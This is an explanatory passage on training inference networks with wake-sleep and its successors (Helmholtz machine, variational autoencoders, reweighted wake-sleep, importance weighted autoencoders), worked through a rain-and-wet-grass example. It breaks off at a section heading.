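# Wake-sleep training and self-generated queries for inference networks

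## Generative models, inference networks and training queries

An inference network is a neural network that takes in an observation and returns probabilities for the hidden causes that could have produced it. It replaces a long calculation with one quick pass, but it must first be trained. The obvious way is to use many observations paired with their true causes, but such pairs are usually scarce because nobody can see the causes. In 1995 Geoffrey Hinton and three colleagues published the wake-sleep algorithm, in which a second model generates these pairs while it is still learning how causes produce observations. Researchers have since taken the idea in several directions, some far from the original, and they disagree about where the training observations should come from and what goes wrong when a learning system generates its own.

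### Generative models and posteriors

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes, written z, produce observations, written x. It assigns a probability p(x,z) to every combination of the two. It usually has two parts: a prior p(z), the probability of each cause before anything is observed, and a likelihood p(x|z), the probability of each observation given a cause. The model is easy to run forwards, by drawing a cause from the prior and then an observation from the likelihood given that cause.

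Take a lawn. Let R mean that it rained overnight and W that the grass is wet in the morning. Rain falls one night in five, so p(R) = 0.2. Rain leaves the grass wet nine times in ten, p(W|R) = 0.9, and one dry night in ten leaves it wet anyway, p(W|not R) = 0.1, perhaps because of dew. Somebody looks out of the window and sees wet grass. The probability that it rained, given what they see, is the posterior, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

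p(R|W) = p(R) p(W|R) / p(W) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Had the grass been dry, the same rule would give 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03.

The denominator, p(W), is the difficult part. It adds up every way the grass could have become wet, and here there are only two. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) explains what happens to this sum in larger models. If the hidden cause has K possible values, the sum has K terms, which is manageable while K is small. If the cause is a list of continuous numbers, the sum becomes an integral that in general cannot be computed exactly, and building the likelihood out of neural networks tends to rule out an exact answer even in fairly simple cases. Several yes-or-no causes also make the sum long, because it must cover every combination of them, and thirty such causes have about a billion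 combinations.

Sometimes even the numerator can't be computed. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies measles reports from 40 British cities between 1944 and 1965. Epidemiologists' simulators turn assumptions about transmission, seasonality and reporting into a series of case counts. Such a simulator can produce any number of series, but it can't necessarily give the probability of the series that a city recorded.

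### What amortized inference buys

Older methods approximate one posterior at a time. Markov chain Monte Carlo generates a long chain of samples whose distribution gradually approaches the posterior. Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Both must start over for each new observation, which may be acceptable for a single dataset but is harder when there are many. In *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024) give the example of a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each of which needs its own estimate of carbon dioxide.

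Amortized inference replaces a new search for each x with a single network q(z|x), trained once, that accepts any x and outputs a distribution over z, for instance as the mean and variance of a Gaussian. For the lawn, the network needs to provide only two numbers, the probability it assigns to rain when the grass is wet and the probability it assigns to rain when the grass is dry. In the applications that Zammit-Mangion and colleagues review, networks that return point estimates take from a few minutes to a few hours to train and then typically run at least a hundred times faster than the classical methods. One group used a million temperature readings to obtain estimates with 95% intervals for more than 2,000 ocean regions in three minutes on one graphics processor.

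This speed comes with extra error, called the amortization gap, which arises when training stops too early or the network is too inflexible to represent the right answer for every x. *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (2024), which introduces a general-purpose network of this kind, lists as a limitation of all such methods that predictions become unreliable on data unlike the training data. For the same reason, *Joint modeling of low and high extremes* (2025), a statistics paper on extreme values, requires the prior that generates the training examples to be vague enough to cover every situation in which anyone may later use the network. Most networks also work for only one generative model, so a new model requires retraining. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, avoid retraining for a broad class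 of models by giving the network a description of the prior and likelihood along with the data.

### Queries, and who answers them

A query to an inference network specifies what is given and what is to be inferred, for example "Given wet grass, did it rain?" or "Given rain, is the grass wet?" A standard variational autoencoder, which pairs a generative model with an inference network, trains the inference network on only one type of query, which asks for the hidden cause given the whole observation. In *Learning undirected models via query training*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Lehrach and George (2019) trained a single network on many types by randomly sampling queries as well as data to compute the training loss.

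As soon as there is more than one possible query, training needs a rule for how often each of them comes up. That rule is the training-query distribution, π. The symbol is the one that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use when they write the training loss as an average:

total loss = average, over queries drawn from π, of the loss on each query

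Training therefore needs both questions and answers good enough to compute the loss, but these can come from different sources. Suppose a surveyor walks round town at dawn and notes which lawns are wet. These are excellent questions, drawn from the world itself, but they come without answers if the surveyor slept through the night.

The alternative is to run the generative model forwards. In 1,000 simulated nights it produces, on average, 200 with rain, of which 180 leave wet grass, and 800 without rain, of which 80 do. That makes 260 wet lawns, 180 of them rained on. A network that learns from these pairs to predict R from W will settle at 180/260, the same 0.69 as before, though nobody has applied Bayes' rule. Each simulated pair is what the wake-sleep literature calls a fantasy. Shen and colleagues explain the trick in general terms. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

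p(x) p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z)

and sampling according to the left side would require the posterior, which is what's missing. Sampling according to the right side requires only a prior and a simulator. Since both sides describe the same pairs, a hard inference problem becomes ordinary supervised learning.

Training on fantasies has two limitations. First, their answers are correct under the model but may be wrong about the world. If it actually rains two nights in five, the correct posterior probability of rain given wet grass is 0.36/0.42, or 0.86, but more fantasies from the old model will not move the network's answer from 0.69. Second, running the model forwards also determines π, the distribution of training queries. In the lawn example, 74% of the queries will be about dry grass, whether or not anyone needs those answers.

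### Two ways to score a wrong answer

The usual measure of how far the network's answer q lies from the true posterior p is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it isn't symmetric, so there are two versions. For wet grass, with q standing for the network's probability of rain:

KL(p||q) = 0.69 log(0.69/q) + 0.31 log(0.31/(1−q))

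KL(q||p) = q log(q/0.69) + (1−q) log((1−q)/0.31)

Suppose the network is overconfident and gives rain a probability of 0.99. With natural logarithms, KL(p||q) is 0.81 and KL(q||p) is 0.32. If the network's probability rises to 1, KL(p||q) becomes infinite, while KL(q||p) rises only to 0.37. KL(p||q) averages over the posterior, which gives a rainless night a probability of 31%, so it is infinite when the network gives that outcome zero probability. KL(q||p) averages over the network's own distribution, so an outcome with zero probability under the network adds nothing to it.

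Dry grass shows the opposite error. The posterior probability of rain is 0.03, and a network that assigns it 0.5 scores 0.57 on KL(p||q) but 1.13 on KL(q||p). If rain always wet the grass, rain would be impossible given dry grass, and KL(q||p) would be infinite for any network that gave rain some probability. Roughly, KL(p||q) penalizes a network for giving too little probability to outcomes that are possible under the posterior, while KL(q||p) penalizes it for giving too much to outcomes that are impossible or nearly so.

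A network flexible enough to match the posterior exactly will do so under either score. Otherwise, the kind of error depends on which score is used. According to Zammit-Mangion and colleagues, minimizing KL(p||q) gives approximations that are too spread out but cover every peak of the posterior, while minimizing KL(q||p) gives approximations that are too narrow and tend to settle on one peak.

Methods that minimize KL(q||p) usually do it by raising the evidence lower bound, which needs no access to the posterior:

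log p(x) ≥ average over z drawn from q(z|x) of [log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)]

The left side exceeds the right by exactly KL(q||p). If the network is certain that it rained when the grass is wet, the left side is log 0.26 = −1.35 and the right is log 0.18 = −1.71. Before rounding, the difference is the 0.37 above.

The choice of score also limits the choice of questions, a point that Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, make explicit. Minimizing KL(p||q) calls for answers drawn from the true posterior, and fantasies deliver those only when the questions come out of the same model. In that case the loss reduces to something easy to compute:

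average over x of KL(p||q) = average over fantasies of −log q(z|x) + a constant

*Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) identifies this loss with the sleep phase of reweighted wake-sleep, a later version of wake-sleep. Training with KL(q||p) instead allows observations from any source, including the real world, because the inference network proposes the causes and the generative model scores them.

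Mittal and colleagues trained the same networks with KL(p||q) and with KL(q||p) on a range of standard statistical models. On a five-dimensional problem with two interchangeable clusters, where the posterior has two equally good peaks, the more flexible networks came closer to samples from a Markov chain when trained on KL(p||q), with a squared distance of 1.2 to 1.8 compared with about 3.0 for KL(q||p). Networks trained on KL(q||p) generally predicted better when there were many parameters. In one of their tests on data that didn't fit the assumed model, prediction error was 14.7 for KL(p||q) and 0.155 for KL(q||p), and it fell to 0.066 when the KL(q||p) network trained on the real kind of data instead of simulations. I would not rely on the gap between 14.7 and 0.155, because KL(p||q) did badly on that family of models even when the model was correct. The drop from 0.155 to 0.066 is better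 evidence that the source of the training queries matters, because only the training data changed.

Goliński, Wood and Rainforth (2019) remark in *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* that the distribution of training datasets, here π, is "chosen somewhat arbitrarily". They explain that π determines how much each dataset counts in training, but that with unlimited capacity the best network would be the same for any π. Real networks have limited capacity, so π can change the result. Suppose a network is so small that it must give the same probability of rain for wet and dry lawns, and it is scored by KL(p||q). Even though every training answer is correct in all three cases, the best probability is 0.20 if the queries come from the model, 0.36 if half of them concern wet grass, and 0.69 if all of them do.

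### Four sources of questions and three disputes

Where, then, do the questions come from? There are four main answers.

- The generative model's fantasies supply all the questions and all the answers, as in the original wake-sleep algorithm.
- Real observations join the fantasies as questions, the network proposes causes for them, and importance weights correct those proposals toward the posterior.
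- The system writes problems for itself and selects which of them to train on.
- In the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate probabilities without having goals, the questions concern statements about the world, and π must give some weight to questions about harm without favouring one future over another that was equally likely beforehand.

The first dispute is about drift. As a generative model learns, both the questions it produces and their correct answers change. When its estimate of p(R) rises from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, the correct answer for the same wet lawn rises from 0.69 to 0.86, so a network trained on the model's earlier fantasies is out of date.

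Another issue is coverage, meaning how much training weight each class of questions receives. Questions that follow a model's habits or a system's past successes may mostly repeat cases that are already easy and include very few of the rare, hard ones.

The last is about goals. Choosing questions well seems to require a standard for what is worth asking, and researchers disagree about whether a system can apply one without coming to prefer some outcomes in the world over others.

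## Training on fantasies alone in the Helmholtz machine

In the original wake-sleep algorithm, real observations train the generative model, while the inference network trains only on fantasies. Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal designed the algorithm for a kind of network that Dayan, Hinton and colleagues (1995) introduced in *The Helmholtz Machine*. They trained the inference network on fantasies for the practical reason that the causes of a fantasy are known, unlike those of a real observation.

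### The machine and what it minimizes

A Helmholtz machine consists of layers of binary units, each either on (1) or off (0). The bottom layer holds the observation x, such as the pixels of an image, and the layers above hold the hidden causes z. Two sets of connections link neighbouring layers. Generative weights run downwards and make up the generative model p(x,z). Recognition weights run upwards and make up the inference network q(z|x). In both directions a unit v adds up its inputs and turns on at random, with probability

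P(s_v = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b_v − Σ_u s_u w_uv))

where s_u is the state of a unit u in the layer that feeds v, w_uv is the weight between them, and b_v is a bias. Given the layer that feeds them, units in the same layer turn on independently of each other.

Hinton's group described the aim of training as reducing the number of bits needed to communicate an image. A sender first transmits the states of the hidden units, then whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct the pixels. Encoding an event with probability r takes −log₂ r bits, so a description z of an image x takes −log₂ p(x,z) bits. Choosing randomly among descriptions can take fewer net bits than always using the shortest one. If two descriptions take 4 bits each, a sender who picks between them at random uses only 3 bits net, because the choice can itself carry one bit of another message.

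Describing the wet lawn of the previous section takes 2.47 bits with "rain" and 3.64 with "no rain". A sender who always chooses "rain" uses 2.47 bits, while one who chooses it 69% of the time, as the posterior prescribes, uses a net 1.94 bits, the minimum. In general, drawing descriptions from the posterior minimizes the net length. This net length is the evidence lower bound with its sign reversed, measured in bits. It has the same form as the Helmholtz free energy of physics, which gives the machine its name. The name also honours Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that perception relies on a generative model.

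### The two phases

One cycle of wake-sleep runs as follows, with ε standing for a small learning rate.

1. The wake phase starts from a real observation, which sets the states of the bottom layer.
2. The recognition weights then run upwards, sampling each layer from the one below, until every hidden unit has a state.
3. For each unit j, the algorithm computes p_j, the probability that the generative weights would have turned j on given the states in the layer above. It changes the generative weight from each unit k in that layer by ε s_k (s_j − p_j).
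4. The sleep phase switches off the recognition weights and runs the generative weights from the top layer down, which produces a fantasy.
5. For each hidden unit k, the algorithm computes q_k, the probability that the recognition weights would have turned k on given the states in the layer below. It changes the recognition weight from each unit j in that layer by ε s_j (s_k − q_k).

Both updates are delta rules, which change each weight in proportion to its input multiplied by the difference between the actual and predicted values. The wake phase updates only the generative weights, and the sleep phase updates only the recognition weights. *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Bornschein and Bengio, 2014) summarizes this as the two networks providing targets for each other.

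### Why fantasies give the right gradient

The previous section stated without proof that training on fantasies minimizes the average KL(p||q). The proof is short, and the sleep rule follows from it. For a single observation x,

KL(p(z|x)||q(z|x)) = Σ_z p(z|x) log p(z|x) − Σ_z p(z|x) log q(z|x)

The first sum doesn't contain the recognition weights, so it is a constant as far as the sleep phase is concerned. Now average over the observations that the model itself produces, each with probability p(x). Because p(x) p(z|x) = p(x,z), the second sum becomes an average over whole fantasies:

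average KL = constant − Σ_x,z p(x,z) log q(z|x)

The recognition weights now appear only inside log q. The probabilities p(x,z) depend on the generative weights, which stay fixed during sleep, so differentiation leaves them alone:

gradient of average KL = − average over fantasies of [gradient of log q(z|x)]

A single fantasy therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. One estimate may point in a poor direction, but the average over fantasies is the exact gradient. The delta rule follows from the contribution of each unit k to log q(z|x), which is s_k log q_k + (1 − s_k) log(1 − q_k). Its derivative with respect to the weight from unit j is s_j (s_k − q_k). The gradient of the KL divergence has a minus sign, which cancels because training moves down that gradient.

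In the lawn example, let q be the network's probability of rain given wet grass. Each fantasy with wet grass and rain pushes q up in proportion to 1 − q, and each one with wet grass but no rain pushes it down in proportion to q. These updates balance when q equals the posterior, 0.69.

Fantasies thus come with labels that are exact draws from the model's posterior, and their supply is unlimited, so the inference network can't overfit a small dataset of questions. The hidden causes can also be discrete. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that discrete causes are awkward for methods that differentiate through a sample from the inference network, which the sleep phase never has to do. Many useful causes are discrete. For example, Kim and colleagues describe models of text in which the hidden cause is the cluster a sentence belongs to, or a chain of labels, one for each word.

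Every update is also local. A weight changes according to the states of the two units it connects and one predicted probability. *Natural Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Várady, Volpi and colleagues, 2020) points out that no error signal has to travel back through the whole network. Hinton's group thought this simplicity made the algorithm interesting as a model of the brain, where it is hard to see how detailed error signals could reach every connection.

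### One cycle on the lawn

Suppose that real grass is wet on half of all mornings, but the model, with p(R) = 0.20, produces wet grass on only 26% of them. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the model learns only p(R) and its other two probabilities stay fixed (0.9 for wet grass after rain, 0.1 after a dry night). Suppose also that a long sleep phase has just ended, so the network's probabilities of rain match the posterior exactly, at 0.6923 for wet grass and 0.0270 for dry.

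In the wake phase the network infers rain or no rain for each real morning. The delta rule moves p(R) toward the fraction of mornings with inferred rain, and if the phase runs long enough p(R) reaches it:

new p(R) = 0.5 × 0.6923 + 0.5 × 0.0270 = 0.3597, or about 0.36

This changes the correct answer to the old question. Given wet grass, the probability of rain is now

p(R|W) = 0.3237 / (0.3237 + 0.0640) = 0.83

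but the network still gives 0.69. More waking would not help, since the same answers would produce the same 0.36. The next sleep phase draws fantasies from the new model, in which 39% of lawns are wet, and moves the network to 0.83 for wet grass and 0.06 for dry. The wake phase after that raises p(R) to 0.45, and the one after that to 0.48. The limit is 0.50, at which point the model's lawns are wet half the time, like the real ones, and the answer for wet grass is 0.90.

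With an exact network, each of these cycles is a step of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical procedure that never makes the data less probable. In practice, wake-sleep lacks this guarantee because it alternates much smaller steps and the network is always somewhat inexact or out of date.

### The first experiments

Hinton's group admitted that wake-sleep relied on several approximations and said that its performance would have to justify it. They first tested it on a toy problem with a known answer. A program generated images of 4 × 4 pixels by choosing vertical or horizontal and then deciding separately whether each of the four bars in that direction should appear. A machine with 16 input units, 8 units in the first hidden layer and a single unit at the top trained on two million of these images. The distribution of its fantasies was almost exactly right, with a divergence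 of 0.10 bit from the true one, and the KL divergence between the network's answers and the model's posterior was 0.08 bit. The group had made the task a little easier by forcing the weights into the pixels to be positive. Without that constraint, the machine still learned the correct distribution, but by a more complicated route that needed more units at the top.

The second test used handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, reduced to 8 × 8 black-and-white pixels. The group trained ten machines, one per digit, on 700 examples each. They assigned each new image to the digit whose machine could describe it in the fewest bits. This gave an error rate of 4.8%, compared with 6.7% for nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the most similar training image. A conventional supervised network had an error rate of 5.6% at best, even though the group used the test data to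 choose the network's size and training time. The wake-sleep result also depended on labels, because the training images had to be sorted by digit.

The machines also compressed the images well. Coding each pixel by its overall frequency took 59.0 bits per image. The ten machines took 33.8 bits, including 3.3 bits to identify which machine was used, and a single larger machine trained on all the digits took 37.3 bits.

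Frey, Hinton and Dayan later made a broader comparison in *Does the Wake-sleep Algorithm Produce Good Density Estimators?* They tested wake-sleep against six other methods on seven datasets and measured how many bits each needed per test example. Two of these methods fit the same generative model as the Helmholtz machine, but without an inference network. The Gibbs machine uses a long chain of random samples to find the posterior for each observation, and the mean field method searches for the best approximation that treats the hidden units as independent. The other four methods were simpler: a mixture model, in which exactly one cause is active at a time; a fully visible network, which predicts each pixel from other pixels without hidden causes; the compression program gzip; and a model that used only the frequency of each pixel.

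Five of the datasets were synthetic, each with 100 binary variables and 100,000 examples, 10,000 for training and 80,000 for testing. The other two used the postal digits, one as single digits and the other as random pairs. The table gives the code length in bits for the five strongest methods. It also gives the entropy, roughly the shortest code length any method could reach, for the datasets where Frey and colleagues could calculate it.

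| Source of the data | Entropy | Wake-sleep | Mean field | Gibbs | Mixture | Fully visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 20 components | 36.5 | 42.7 | 42.2 | 44.1 | 36.7 | 50.9 |
| Belief network, one hidden layer | 63.5 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 67.8 |
| Belief network, four hidden layers | unknown | 58.5 | 58.4 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 60.6 |
| Markov random field | 19.2 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 26.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
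| Ten independent random fields | 36.8 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 49.6 | 38.2 |
| Single digits | – | 39.1 | 39.5 | not run | 37.5 | 35.9 |
| Pairs of digits | – | 80.4 | 80.7 | not run | 92.7 | 72.9 |

The clearest advantage of wake-sleep was speed. On the five synthetic datasets it trained for 21 hours in total, compared with 380 for mean field and 962 for Gibbs sampling, which was too slow to run on the digits. Its performance was close to that of mean field on every dataset. But on both digit tasks the fully visible network outperformed wake-sleep and trained about a hundred times faster, so Frey and colleagues recommended trying the simple methods first.

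Wake-sleep did worst on the mixture data, where it needed 6.2 bits more than the entropy because it failed to learn that only one cause should be active at a time. Training on fantasies probably didn't cause this failure, since mean field and Gibbs sampling did about as badly with the same generative model and neither uses fantasies.

### Two departures from a single objective

The wake phase raises the evidence lower bound, but the sleep phase departs from that objective in two ways, both of which Hinton's group acknowledged in 1995. If both phases raised the bound, the two networks would share a single objective and training could not cycle.

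The sleep phase reduces KL(p||q), whereas the gap between the lower bound and log p(x) is KL(q||p). This makes no difference if the network can match the posterior exactly, but the network in a Helmholtz machine often can't, because its units turn on independently within a layer. Suppose a wet lawn always means either rain or a sprinkler, with equal probability and never both. Half the wet fantasies contain rain and half contain a sprinkler, so the sleep phase trains the network to give each a probability of 0.5. When the network then draws the two causes independently for a real wet lawn, it draws both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. Half of the wake phase's updates for wet lawns therefore use combinations that are impossible under the model. Minimizing KL(q||p) would instead make the network pick the same cause every time, such as rain, which is overconfident but at least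 possible.

Hinton's group considered this a potentially very serious limitation, but not necessarily a fatal one. The wake phase raises log p(x) minus KL(q||p), so among generative models that fit the data equally well, it favours those whose posteriors the network can match. The 0.08 bit in the bars experiment suggests that this happened there. Vértes and Sahani (2018), however, argue in *Flexible and accurate inference and learning for deep generative models* that treating hidden units as independent biases the learned model, as it does in other variational methods, and that in wake-sleep it may also prevent convergence.

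The sleep phase's other departure from the lower bound is in its distribution of questions. The lower bound averages over real observations, but the sleep phase averages over fantasies, which may look nothing like the data early in training. Again, this would not affect a sufficiently flexible network. The tiny network from the previous section is at the opposite extreme, because it must give the same probability of rain for wet and dry lawns. If p(R) is 0.20, training on fantasies moves the network's answer to 0.20. The wake phase then infers rain on 20% of real mornings and leaves p(R) unchanged, even though half of the real lawns are wet. If the network were trained with the same score on real lawns, its best single answer would be 0.36, and p(R) would begin to rise.

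The departures hurt performance more in some experiments than in others. Mean field has neither, since it minimizes KL(q||p) on real observations, yet in the comparison by Frey and colleagues it never beat wake-sleep by more than half a bit. The gap was wider in later experiments with larger models.

### How variational autoencoders restored a single objective

The direct remedy is to train both networks on the evidence lower bound, using real observations. Hinton and his colleagues knew of this option in 1995, but the obvious way of estimating the gradient was too noisy for large networks. The noise arises because the causes now come from the inference network, so the distribution of the samples changes with the very weights that are being trained. The gradient for one observation is

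average over z drawn from q(z|x) of [(log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)) × gradient of log q(z|x)]

This gradient has a factor that the sleep gradient lacks, the learning signal. In the wet grass example, with the network starting at q = 0.5 under the original model, the learning signal is −1.02 if the network draws rain and −1.83 if it draws no rain. Both are negative, so each update makes the value just drawn less likely. A draw of rain changes the input to the rain unit by −0.51 and a draw of no rain changes it by +0.92, before multiplication by the learning rate. The average, +0.20, is correct, but the individual updates have opposite signs. With hundreds of pixels, the learning signal can be around −100, and the noise grows accordingly.

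Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, avoided the problem by changing how the network draws its samples. Their method, the variational autoencoder, has the inference network output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each observation and computes the hidden cause as

z = μ + σ × noise

where the noise comes from a fixed Gaussian. A small change in the weights now moves z smoothly, and calculus can trace its effect on the lower bound. Both departures disappear, because the two networks climb the same bound on the same real data. Kingma and Welling compared this with wake-sleep, using the same inference network for both, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and on a smaller set of face images. The variational autoencoder converged considerably faster and reached a better bound in every experiment, at the same computational cost per example.

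The method can no longer use discrete causes, because a small change in the weights of a binary unit either leaves its sampled state alone or flips it, so there is no gradient to follow. The updates are also no longer local, since the error passes back through the generative model and into the inference network. The method also has to compute p(x,z) and differentiate it, whereas a sleep phase needs only samples, which even a simulator with unknown probabilities can supply.

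For discrete causes, Mnih and Gregor (2014), in *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks*, returned to the noisy gradient and made it usable, mainly by subtracting a baseline from the learning signal. This leaves the average gradient unchanged. In the lawn example, subtracting the average signal of −1.43 leaves +0.41 for rain and −0.41 for no rain, and both draws then produce the same update of +0.20. Real problems are less simple, so Mnih and Gregor trained an additional neural network to predict a baseline for each observation and also rescaled the signal as its size changed. Without any such corrections, training barely made progress.

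With them switched on, the method beat wake-sleep on MNIST for all seven models that Mnih and Gregor compared, by between 3.4 and 8.6 nats per image (a nat is 1.44 bits). For example, a model with one layer of 200 hidden units scored 113.1 nats, compared with 120.8 for wake-sleep, where lower is better. These gaps are much larger than the half bit that separated mean field from wake-sleep in the 1990s. The MNIST images have 784 pixels instead of 64 and the models were larger, so a mismatch between the phases can have a larger effect. The older mean field method was also at a disadvantage because, as Mnih and Gregor explain, it optimized a looser bound.

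However, the measure probably favours the newer method. The scores are negated lower bounds on the log-likelihood, so they include the KL(q||p) term, which the newer method minimizes and wake-sleep does not. When Bornschein and Bengio trained the same 200-unit model with wake-sleep, they obtained almost the same bound, 120.7, but a more accurate estimate put the negative log-likelihood at 116.3. More than half of the apparent gap could therefore come from the KL term, but the exact share can't be determined without a similar estimate for the newer method.

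Using a single objective also doesn't help when the network is too small. For the tiny network that can't tell wet lawns from dry ones, the highest lower bound on the half-wet data is −1.20 for every value of p(R), reached when the network's answer equals p(R). A model that starts with p(R) at 0.20 would therefore stay there, as it does under wake-sleep.

### When the model does not move

Both departures concern a conflict between two networks learning at once. Many current inference networks, including the kind that Zammit-Mangion and colleagues review, avoid this conflict because scientists fix the generative model before training. The inference network then trains only on simulations from that model, which amounts to a sleep phase without a wake phase. KL(p||q) becomes the only objective, the labels stay correct throughout, and more training can only bring a sufficiently flexible network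 closer to the posterior.

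## Adding real observations through reweighted wake-sleep

Since early fantasies may look little like real data, an alternative is to train the inference network on the real observations it will have to interpret. But these observations come without their causes. To address this, Bornschein and Bengio introduced reweighted wake-sleep in 2014, which has the network guess several causes for each real observation, then weights each guess by how well the generative model supports it.

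### Weighting the network's guesses

Go back to the lawn with p(R) = 0.2, and suppose the network gives rain a probability of 0.5 when the grass is wet. It guesses twice, once "rain" and once "no rain". Each guess z receives an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the generative model to its probability under the network:

w = p(x,z) / q(z|x)

The weight is 0.18/0.5 = 0.36 for rain and 0.08/0.5 = 0.16 for no rain. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives the posterior probabilities, 0.69 and 0.31. The calculation uses only p(x,z), which is usually easy to compute, and needs no sum over all possible causes. The mean of the two weights, 0.26, is the correct value of p(W).

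This works in general because multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

p(x) = Σ_z p(x,z) = Σ_z q(z|x) × p(x,z)/q(z|x) = average of w over z drawn from q(z|x)

So the mean weight of K guesses is an unbiased estimate of p(x). Training the generative model requires the gradient of log p(x), and the same trick supplies it:

gradient of log p(x) = (1/p(x)) Σ_z p(x,z) × gradient of log p(x,z)

= (1/p(x)) × average over z drawn from q(z|x) of [w × gradient of log p(x,z)]

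Replacing the average with K guesses and p(x) with their mean weight gives Bornschein and Bengio's estimator:

gradient of log p(x) ≈ Σ_k v_k × gradient of log p(x,z_k), where v_k = w_k / (w_1 + … + w_K)

One round of training then goes as follows.

1. Take a real observation x and draw K guesses z_1, …, z_K from q(z|x).
2. Compute the weight of each guess and normalize the weights so that they add up to 1.
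3. Update the generative model with the estimator above.
4. Optionally, update the inference network with the same weights, using the gradient of log q(z_k|x) in place of log p(x,z_k).
5. Optionally, draw a fantasy and update the inference network on it, as in the original sleep phase.

With K = 1, the single weight normalizes to 1. Step 3 then raises log p(x,z) for a single guess, which is the wake phase of the Helmholtz machine. The original algorithm is therefore the special case with K = 1 and no step 4.

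A single guess gives a biased gradient because the estimator divides by an estimate of p(x). More guesses reduce the bias. In the lawn example, when the network gives rain a probability of 0.5, the share of the weight that goes to rain averages 0.50 with one guess, 0.60 with two, 0.66 with five and 0.68 with twenty. The true value is 0.69. The average is still well below this with two guesses because half the time the network guesses the same cause twice, and the weights then can't compare the two causes.

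With enough guesses, a poor network no longer distorts the generative model's training. The tiny network that gives the same output for wet and dry lawns left p(R) stuck at 0.20. The weights change that output from 0.20 to roughly 0.69 for wet lawns and 0.03 for dry ones, so p(R) now climbs to 0.50, as it did with an exact network. The network is still as inaccurate as before, but the model now learns from the weighted guesses.

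### Updating the inference network awake or asleep

Step 4 is the wake update of the inference network, and step 5 is the sleep update. Both are meant to reduce KL(p||q), which penalizes a network for missing possible causes. The wake update averages over real observations, but it only approximates the model's posterior for each one, using K weighted guesses. The sleep update uses observations generated by the model, each paired with an exact draw from the model's posterior.

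Bornschein and Bengio compared the sleep and wake updates on MNIST digits, using a model with hidden layers of 10, 200 and 200 units. The estimated log-likelihood (in nats, higher is better) was −93.4 with the sleep update alone, −92.8 with the wake update alone and −91.9 with both. A control model whose inference network was never trained reached −171.4. The 0.6-nat difference between sleep and wake is hard to interpret, since the likelihood estimates in the paper's main MNIST comparison have an uncertainty of about 0.4. The advantage of using both is clearer, and it generally held when they repeated the test on other architectures, so they used both from then on.

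Most of the improvement over classic wake-sleep had other causes. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on MNIST for three models (lower is better). The "richer" inference network draws the units of a layer one at a time, so each can depend on those already drawn.

| Hidden layers | Wake-sleep | Reweighted, same kind of inference network | Reweighted, richer inference network |
|---|---|---|---|
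| 200 | 116.3 | 103.1 | 95.0 |
| 200, 200 | 106.9 | 93.4 | 91.1 |
| 200, 200, 200 | 101.3 | 90.1 | 88.9 |

The richer network addresses the problem of the lawn wetted by either rain or a sprinkler, because it can set the sprinkler to "off" once it has drawn "rain". Sampling is slower, though, because the units can't all be drawn at once.

Five guesses were usually enough with the richer layers, and about 25 with the simple ones. Reweighting didn't always help. When Bornschein and Bengio retrained a rival method's best published model, which had a single layer of hidden causes, they got 84.18 nats compared with the original 84.13.

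### A single objective from the same weights

Reweighted wake-sleep still trains its two networks on different objectives. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, used the same weights to build one objective for both. It is a lower bound on log p(x):

L_K = average over K guesses from q(z|x) of log[(w_1 + … + w_K)/K]

With K = 1, this is the evidence lower bound of the variational autoencoder. Burda and colleagues proved that the bound never gets looser as K grows, and that it approaches log p(x) if the weights have an upper limit. For wet grass and a network that outputs 0.5, L_1 is −1.43 and L_2 is −1.39, while log p(W) is −1.35.

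The motivation was that the ordinary bound heavily penalizes a network for every sample that lands where the posterior is low, which pushes the generative model toward posteriors that are easy to approximate. A network that puts only a fifth of its samples where the posterior is high may still be usable if the weights discard the rest. On MNIST, raising the number of samples K from 1 to 50 lowered the negative log-likelihood from 86.76 to 84.78 for a model with one layer of hidden causes and from 85.33 to 82.90 for one with two. The same increase helped a one-layer variational autoencoder much less, lowering its negative log-likelihood from 86.76 to 86.35. The importance weighted models also used more of their hidden dimensions, 25 instead of 19 in the one-layer case.

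The generative model's update is identical in the two methods. Bornschein and Bengio regard it as a biased estimate of the gradient of log p(x), and Burda and colleagues as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of L_K. The methods differ in how they update the inference network, where using the single objective L_K causes a problem. As K grows, L_K approaches log p(x) for almost any q, so the choice of q affects it less and less. Tucker, Lawson and colleagues (2018), in *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives*, recount an earlier group's finding that, as a result, the inference network's average gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/K but its noise only in proportion to 1/√K. A larger K therefore helps the generative model by tightening the bound but makes the inference network harder to train. Using a hundred times as many guesses cuts the signal-to-noise ratio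 to a tenth of its previous value.

### When the sleep update helps

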